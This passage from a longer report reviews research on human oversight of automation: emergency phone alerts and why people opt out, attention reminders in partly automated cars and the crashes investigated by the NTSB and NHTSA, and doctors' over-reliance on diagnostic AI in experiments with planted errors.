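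It is useful to distinguish alert fatigue from opting out because either can happen without the other. Someone may turn off Amber Alerts after a single one at 3 a.m., without having alert fatigue. Someone else may be worn out by a week of necessary wildfire warnings and still want to receive the next one.

Sutton and Wood based their account on interviews with emergency managers and on written survey answers from managers and the public. It is good evidence of how people explain their reactions, but it cannot show how many people opt out for each reason. A South Korean survey about Covid alerts, *Effects of COVID-19 Emergency Alert Text Messages on Practicing Preventive Behaviors*, counted people's reasons for not reading the messages. Of the 104 people who rarely or never read them, 70% said the authorities sent them too often. But this group was only about a tenth of the sample, and not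 reading a message is different from switching alerts off.

In the RAND data, states that issued more Amber Alerts had higher opt-out rates. Steratore stressed that these are "correlations and not causal claims". Texas differs from other states in many ways, and nobody followed the same people before and after they received more alerts. Sutton told Congress that researchers do not know whether people opt out because of fatigue.

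Frequent alerts probably cause some opting out. People in Texas most often switch off the type of alert that the state sends unusually often, which general distrust of the government would not easily explain. But Texas also sends those alerts to unusually large areas, so the data cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of their irrelevance. The state should send fewer alerts if the number drives people away, but it could send just as many to smaller areas if the problem is irrelevance. Comparing opt-outs before and after a state made only one of these changes would help settle the question.

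Better wording may also help. Sutton reports that only 8.5% of the phone alerts sent from 2012 to 2022 included all five things people need: who sent the message, what the danger is, where it is, when it will arrive and what to do. CBS News Texas reviewed more than 200 Amber Alerts and found that 48% did not describe a vehicle. People who get such an alert may have nothing to look for, even if they are in the right place.

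### What the FCC has changed

The FCC has approved alerts without the alarm tone, which officials could use for less urgent messages. In December 2025, Sutton said it was still uncertain when phones would fully support these alerts.

The FCC has also required phone companies to target alerts more narrowly. Most phones in the RAND survey met the newest technical standard, which allows narrower targeting, but at least one in ten used an older one. Narrower targeting helps only if officials choose a small area. The FCC regulates phone companies and broadcasters, not the authorities that write and send alerts, so its rules cannot stop Texas from sending an Amber Alert to the whole state.

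In June 2026 the FCC proposed giving each alert the same identification number on every network, to stop phones from showing duplicates. Phones are already supposed to hide an alert they have shown before, but they recognise it by a number that differs between phone companies. A phone that switches to another company's network can therefore show the same alert again. One company uses different numbers for its older and newer networks, so its customers can get duplicates without leaving it. The FCC says these mismatched numbers may have caused some of the repeated alerts that confused people during the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires (FCC, 2026).

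The proposal was still open on 29 September 2026, the FCC's deadline for replies to public comments. In June, the FCC did adopt security requirements for broadcasters and other companies that carry alerts on radio and television.

It also proposed that those companies reject internet-based alerts without a valid digital signature, which proves who sent a message. This would make alerts harder to fake, but it would not have stopped the Hawaii alert, which an authorised officer sent from the agency's own account.

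### Relying on the phone

The phone system reaches most people quickly, in large part because alerts are on by default. Colorado relies heavily on local alert systems that residents must sign up for, and the Natural Hazards Center (2024) found that most localities there reported sign-up rates below 40%. In Texas, where the opt-out rate for phone alerts is high, about 70% of people had still left every type of alert on.

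Phone alerts miss some groups more than others. In the RAND survey, people in more rural areas were less likely to report receiving the test. Parker thought weaker networks were the likely reason. People over 65 also reported low rates of receipt, though some may have received the alert without recognising it.

The fire that destroyed much of Paradise, California, in November 2018 showed how phone warnings can fail. Butte County had hired a company to send alerts to residents who registered, and FEMA had approved the county to use the national alert system. According to Harvard's Ash Center (2026), a power company employee saw the fire at about 6:20 a.m., seven miles from the town, but had no mobile reception and had to report it by company radio. Many residents never received an official warning, and 85 people died. A registration system and a national system provide little backup for each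 other if both depend on the same phones and the same damaged or missing network.

A bill in Congress would require new cars to have AM radio, partly so that warnings could get through when mobile and internet systems are down. Sirens and door-to-door visits by officers can also reach people whose phones are off.

Sending an alert over several channels helps it reach people when one network fails, but does not necessarily protect them from a false message. In Hawaii, people who turned on a television or radio to check the missile alert could find the same warning there, because one click had sent it to phones, television and radio. They needed a source that had not repeated the officer's mistake. Many tried to phone the agency, but some could not get through.

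## Attention reminders in partly automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars have to keep watching the road while they have nothing to do, and the car reminds them if they seem to have stopped watching. This differs from a phone alert, where the person who receives it has to decide whether to act on it.

In partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches for hazards and takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2, and Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. These systems keep the car in its lane and slow it behind other traffic, often for miles at a time. But they can miss a hazard without alerting the driver, so a complacent driver can make an omission error at motorway speed.

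### How the car checks for attention

Cars cannot measure attention directly, so they rely on outward signs. Some have sensors that detect force or touch on the steering wheel, and others have a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. A force sensor may miss a hand resting on the wheel but will register a nudge from a knee. A camera can detect where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has taken in what is there.

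If the sign is missing, the car gives a reminder that becomes more insistent until the driver responds. Autopilot had four stages in the 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on a force sensor at the time:

| Stage | What the driver saw and heard |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly and a flashing blue light |
| 2 | The icon in red, faster flashing and a short tone |
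| 3 | Two short tones |
| 4 | A large red icon and a continuous tone, while the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip |

The silent stage usually lasted up to 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel more than a quarter of a mile. Designers start with a silent message because it is less annoying and doesn't startle drivers into swerving. But a driver who is looking at a phone doesn't see a silent message on a screen.

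### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied how 14 people responded to these reminders over a month. The study was a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers. None of the drivers had used partial automation before. After training, they used a Model 3 as their own car while cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the screen.

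The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Only 72 of these went beyond the silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

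The drivers learned to respond before the tones began, but they also set off more reminders. In the first week, four out of five reminders were false alarms, because the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough. By the fourth week, most reminders were correct because drivers were letting go of the wheel more often. The table's combined rows show that reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from roughly 53 per 1,000 miles to 190.

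That estimate is rough, because the cameras could not always show the hands and a few drivers accounted for many of the reminders. But a statistical model that allowed for differences between drivers gave a result in the same direction. In the periods around silent-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share they spent on things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, eating or talking to passengers, rose by nine points.

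Drivers usually silenced a reminder by nudging the steering wheel. One time in seven, they instead turned a small dial on the wheel, which Autopilot also accepted. They moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body 126 times.

Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, so they may not have understood the penalty. The cameras showed the driver's hands in nine lockouts, and in eight of these a hand was already on the wheel when the reminder began. Some drivers may have believed they were already doing what the car required.

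### Attention, or the action that silences the reminder

The reminders changed what drivers did with their hands much more than what they did with their eyes. The table shows averages for reminders that stopped at the silent stage.

| Share of time | 10 seconds before | During | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hands on the wheel | 48% | 40% | 35% |
| Looking at the road | 77% | 56% | 74% |
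| Activities unrelated to driving | 26% | not given | 23% |

While a reminder was showing, drivers looked at the road less because they had to look at the central screen to read it. Afterwards, they looked at the road no more than before it appeared.

Their timing also suggests they were learning to deal with the reminder. Drivers who had let go of the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back in both the first week and the fourth, but by the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner. IIHS's president, David Harkey, blamed the design for teaching drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

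Harkey's explanation fits the data, but the reminders may not have caused the growing inattention. Every driver received them, so nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without them. They might have looked away even more as they came to trust the car. The drivers were also getting used to a new car. The researchers examined only the seconds around each reminder, so they could not measure attention over a whole trip.

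Studies of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also requires hands on the wheel, found that drivers similarly disengaged over time. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an earlier month-long study, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

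In the newer Volvo study, 29 people drove for four weeks each, some after Volvo updated its reminders. Those with the new reminders did not become more distracted as the month went on, but were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove a lot on motorways, so the update may not explain the difference.

The reminders taught drivers to avoid long lapses, which has some value because the risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away. But the drivers offset this with more frequent short lapses. The Tesla study is good evidence that reminders can change behaviour, but not that they make people watch the road. Prompt responses to such reminders would therefore be a poor measure of how well someone was supervising the car.

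### The San Antonio crash

A camera avoids some of these problems because it checks the eyes. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with such a camera hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reconstructed where the Ford driver was looking in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

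BlueCruise was on in hands-free mode, which works only on motorways Ford has approved. In this mode the driver does not have to hold the wheel but must watch the road. If the camera detected that the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, the car gave a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look up, it gave a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally braked. But looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds reset the five-second clock.

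The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car alerted him 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent four of the five seconds looking away from the road, but each glance back restarted the system's timer, and the system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

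The Ford hit the Honda at almost 75 mph. Neither the driver nor the car had braked. Shortly before, another driver, who was controlling her own speed, had seen the Honda in time to change lanes.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. The separate emergency braking system could respond at that speed, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to recognise a stationary car in these conditions. Ford's decision to accept more missed detections to avoid false alarms may be reasonable, but it leaves the driver as the main protection against a stationary car, and the owner's manual did not explain this limit.

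The NTSB concluded that the monitoring design did not effectively reduce distraction. Its formal statement of probable cause named the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation, but not the monitoring design. Contributing factors were the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road, which may have been due to its driver being drunk. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. Ford's statement and the NTSB's conclusion about the design can both be true, since the monitor worked as Ford had designed it.

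Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter criteria for its top ratings:

| | The 2022 Ford | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Could count as looking at the road | The system must detect it |

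The last row concerns a crash eight days later that killed two people in Philadelphia and involved another Mach-E using BlueCruise. The driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. When investigators put a person in the same position as the driver in a similar car, the camera system classified looking at a phone on top of the wheel as looking at the windscreen.

Euro NCAP's criteria would have triggered both San Antonio alerts at least two seconds earlier, but might not have prevented the crash. The detailed gaze record begins three seconds after the last alert. If the driver looked at the road for two of those three seconds, the count of time spent looking away would have restarted and reached only four seconds by the time of the crash.

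He had also received two alerts in about 20 seconds without starting to pay attention. The car treated the second as a new lapse and restarted the alert sequence. Mueller and colleagues suggest studying systems that account for how often a driver has needed reminders and how far those reminders escalated. In San Antonio, such a system could have given a stronger second alert or slowed the car.

### The Autopilot recall

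The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had meanwhile spent more than two years investigating Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because the other driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
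- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had turned off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse by the driver. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a "weak driver engagement system" with controls that encouraged drivers to trust it. The crash counts alone cannot show how dangerous Autopilot was, because they leave out the miles driven without a crash. But the 211 frontal crashes are strong evidence that the reminders often failed to keep drivers ready to act.

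In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes. Tesla made the text of the reminders larger and moved it higher on the screen in two models. It tightened the attention checks just after a driver turned Autopilot on, and near traffic controls away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored reminders would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option that made the car slow down noticeably if the driver turned off the automated steering by accident.

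NHTSA doubted that Tesla's update was enough and opened a review in April 2024. It knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, across all three groups. When its testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The option to prevent accidental steering changes was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could switch it off again, even while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the new checks that followed activation, and NHTSA asked why.

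These concerns did not establish that the recall had failed. Twenty crashes show that the update did not solve the problem completely, but the crash rate could still have fallen. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Tesla carried out the recall but did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

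By January 2026, 99% of the cars had the update with the new reminders, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention.

The suspension was probably the most promising change, because its consequences last beyond the trip. In the Tesla study, lockouts became rarer, and the driver who had the most lockouts also became quicker to respond. But a suspension can deter only behaviour that the car detects, so a driver who nudges the wheel in time might never receive one.

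### How inattention becomes ordinary

Drivers can start with the wrong idea of what the car does. Manufacturers sometimes use names that imply a car can drive itself, as IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* points out. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, for example, still needs a driver to supervise it.

CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022) describes a survey in which regular users of systems from Tesla, Cadillac and Nissan often treated their cars as self-driving, despite warnings and well-publicised crashes. The NTSB cites survey results in which 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their cars this way. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

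The NTSB suspects that marketing contributes to such beliefs. The survey cannot isolate the effect of marketing, because the systems and their buyers also differ. Experience with the system may matter more. The NTSB noted that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash or in its earlier investigations of partial automation.

A driver who looks at a message on an empty motorway usually looks up to find the car still in its lane. After hundreds of trips like this, looking at messages while driving can seem normal, much as leaving alerts unread can become normal for a nurse. The timing of reminders may add to this. If a car gives no reminder until a driver has looked away for five seconds, drivers may come to think they are allowed to look away for that long.

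Better automation can make drivers less attentive by giving them fewer reasons to intervene. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did considerably more activities unrelated to driving with a manufacturer's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one.

### What the safety figures can show

IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes, a benefit that might have made some loss of attention acceptable. Harkey compared partial automation to "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The clearest results came from BMW and Nissan cars, but these were five to eleven years old, and *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* notes that newer systems may be safer.

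Manufacturers' crash reports cannot settle the question either. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported about 35. These counts cannot be used to compare the cars' safety, because Tesla learns of most of its reported crashes from data its cars send, whereas Ford's data programmes did not even transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post the driver had written on an owners' forum.

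### Rules and other designs

Since 2024, the EU has required new car models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and it set July 2026 as the date for extending this to all new cars. The systems must track where drivers look, including when they are driving manually. The US had no equivalent requirement in March 2026, when the NTSB called for one. The NTSB wants monitors that add up short glances away from the road, recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight and alert drivers early enough to limit how long they look away.

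In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop standards for driver monitoring. SAE International never replied, and NHTSA was still doing research in late 2025. Meanwhile, independent ratings put some pressure on manufacturers. In its first ratings of the safeguards in 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024).

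Drivers also need to know when the system is not working well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving may have failed to detect that it could not see well enough and to warn the driver properly. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of these crashes to a stage that typically precedes a possible recall and extended it to about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

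Another approach is to give drivers something useful to do, such as making small steering corrections, which some cars allow without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. This is only what people said they would do, but the idea is sound because correcting the steering is part of driving, unlike nudging the wheel every few seconds. BlueCruise also allowed such corrections but did not require them in hands-free mode, and the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel.

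## Doctors working with diagnostic AI that fails

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may have only a faint sound or a shadow on an image to check it against, while a driver who looks up from a screen can see a stationary car ahead. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch the errors of a diagnostic AI that gradually stops working.

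### Forty heart sounds

The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal (a murmur, for example). A laptop displayed two pictures of each sound and an AI system's verdict. According to the instructions, the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

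The researchers had set the AI's verdicts by hand. The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The pictures in the last ten also came from different recordings than the sounds, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording and rate their confidence before seeing the verdict, and could then change their answer. This procedure is a form of cognitive forcing.

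Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Experience made no difference to the results.

Participants who answered before seeing the verdict were about as accurate in their first answers at the end as at the beginning, so the recordings had not become harder. Yet their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed with them.

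Such doubt was reasonable in any single case. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and believes the 96% figure should expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements, if their errors are unrelated. But that doctor should also expect to disagree with the AI on only about two recordings in ten, and would have disagreed on about eight in the last block. To detect the failure, participants had to notice how often they disagreed with the AI, without being told which of their answers were right.

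### Two standards for successful oversight

The paper proposes two ways to define successful oversight. The person and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone, or do no worse than the person alone.

| Block | AI alone | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No (81.5%) | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes (58.3%) | No |

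In the first block, participants did at least as well as they would have without the AI, but they would have scored higher by copying it. In the other three blocks, they did at least as well as the AI, but they would have scored higher by ignoring it.

The first standard is very easy to meet when the AI fails badly. In the last block, a person could have met it by tossing a coin. The second standard is more useful when the AI malfunctions, because it measures whether adding the AI did harm. But it is too easy to meet when the AI is much better than the person and the person overrules it. A hospital that wants the best result for patients would have to compare the pair with whichever does better alone, and by that measure the participants fell short in all four blocks.

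The comparison is rough because the unaided scores come only from the 24 people who answered first. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, but the stable first answers make this unlikely. Nobody can tell how much of the result in the last block came from the mismatched pictures. A real fault might also be subtler or intermittent, and so harder to notice.

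### Making people judge first

Doctors used cognitive forcing against their own errors before anyone applied it to AI. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs, for example, interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people rarely assess each recommendation, because that takes effort, and instead decide whether to follow the AI from a general impression of how good it is. An explanation therefore does little if nobody works through it. Seeing the AI's answer first can also anchor people, so that they start from that answer and adjust it too little.

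In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had one of three forcing designs: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table gives the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

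| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals that the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those meals. The designs did not noticeably raise the total number of correct answers, so people probably did worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ significantly. People found them more complex than seeing the AI's answer at once, and the people who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best when it was wrong.

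Schlicker and colleagues had therefore expected the participants who judged first to do better when the AI failed. Overall they did no better, and in the last block they did worse, scoring 52.1% against 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they had given up correct judgements for the AI's wrong ones. This resembles strong automation bias, which was rare in the Berlin life-support experiments. However, a heart murmur is much more ambiguous than a flow meter reading.

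The gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The two groups' scores changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but the difference between their averages in the last block, tested using the reported spread, falls just short of statistical significance. If the gap is real, one possible reason is that people who answer "normal" and then see "abnormal" from a supposedly excellent system may conclude that they made a mistake, and after this happens several times, may stop trusting their ears.

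The two experiments also differed in how easily people could check the AI. When the simulated AI was wrong about a meal, it had missed the main ingredient, which anyone could see by comparing its list of ingredients with the picture. The heart-sound AI was harder to check because it gave a one-word verdict on an ambiguous recording. Forcing makes people look at the evidence, so it should help most when the evidence clearly shows whether the AI is right.

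Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice helps less when the AI works well. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they consulted an AI first and 82% when they worked alone before consulting it, compared with 75% for those who used only conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who consulted the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is to be expected when the advice is usually right, because clinicians gain more the further they move towards it.

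### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Radiologists were easy to mislead even before language models came into medical use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

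| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped here, unlike in the heart-sound study, but even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. The AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow advice.

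A diagnostic AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag disease. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without the AI. This is a large omission effect, but the study was small and deliberately included many errors.

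The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* used a real AI that made its own mistakes. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. When they worked without the AI, the countdown raised the average error in their estimates of the percentage of tumour cells from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI's help, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

When experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, their average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Experts gave the AI's figure more weight when they were hurried, and those with more years in the job gave it less. Two weeks passed between the unaided and aided estimates, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Some of the harmful switches may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists often disagree about such estimates.

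Training did not protect the 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

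Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Only half of their cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped, as a lesson about automation errors did in NASA's simulated flight experiments.

### When explanations and confidence displays help

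An interface can change people's decisions without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, separated the two effects with signal detection theory. Their 290 participants were members of the public who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. If H is the share of sets with the theme that a person accepts, and F the share of sets without it that they accept, then

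d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the person tells the two kinds of set apart. The threshold, c, is how much evidence the person needs before accepting.

An AI that was right 70% of the time left sensitivity and overall accuracy unchanged but lowered the threshold, by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when the AI added an explanation and signs of uncertainty. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while people given a bare recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

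The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, was not necessarily harmful, because participants without recommendations were very cautious. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, lowering the threshold from the study's baseline of 1.16 to 0.82 would raise correct acceptances from 25% to 37% and false ones from 5% to 9%. If half of the sets contained the theme, that person would answer correctly more often. In a criminal investigation, the paper's own example, the extra false accusations could matter more than the gain in correct answers.

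Explanations in medicine often seem to make people more willing to agree with the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a language model. When doctors judged that a citation supported the model's answer, those who had been wrong were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% instead of 34%), but those who had been right were much less likely to resist wrong advice (35% instead of 92%). Some may have approved of the citation because the advice had already convinced them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

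The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with or without help from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
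|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain, and the paper concludes that it helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. The AI's diagnoses were also more accurate in the reasoning format. Reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant benefit in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The evidence for caution with ranked lists is clearer. Doctors use these lists to keep an open mind,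 but the radiologists usually followed the top entry even when it was wrong.

A display that distinguishes good advice from bad has a better chance of raising sensitivity. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. In three of the cases, the advice contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

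This result is promising, and doctors can read the light at a glance. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other models could probably spot them easily. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, similar models may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green. The doctors also saw the lights and the general accuracy figure together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

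An accuracy figure of 96% is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, as was the word "Verify" in NASA's experiments. A useful confidence display has to change when the advice is wrong, and a useful explanation has to contain something the doctor can check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

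### What doctors gain when the AI works

Experiments with planted errors measure the harm from bad advice, which patients experience together with the benefit from good advice. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in 2026, measured the sum of the two. It assigned 105,934 women at random to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez gives the results:

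| | With AI support | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, and the trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. The trial is still much stronger evidence about ordinary screening than the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in such tasks because it points to a spot on an image that a radiologist can quickly inspect.

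Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors reasoned through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

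The Swedish trial tested an AI that was working properly, so it does not show whether radiologists would notice if the system began to fail, or how well they would read mammograms if it suddenly became unavailable.

### Working without the AI again

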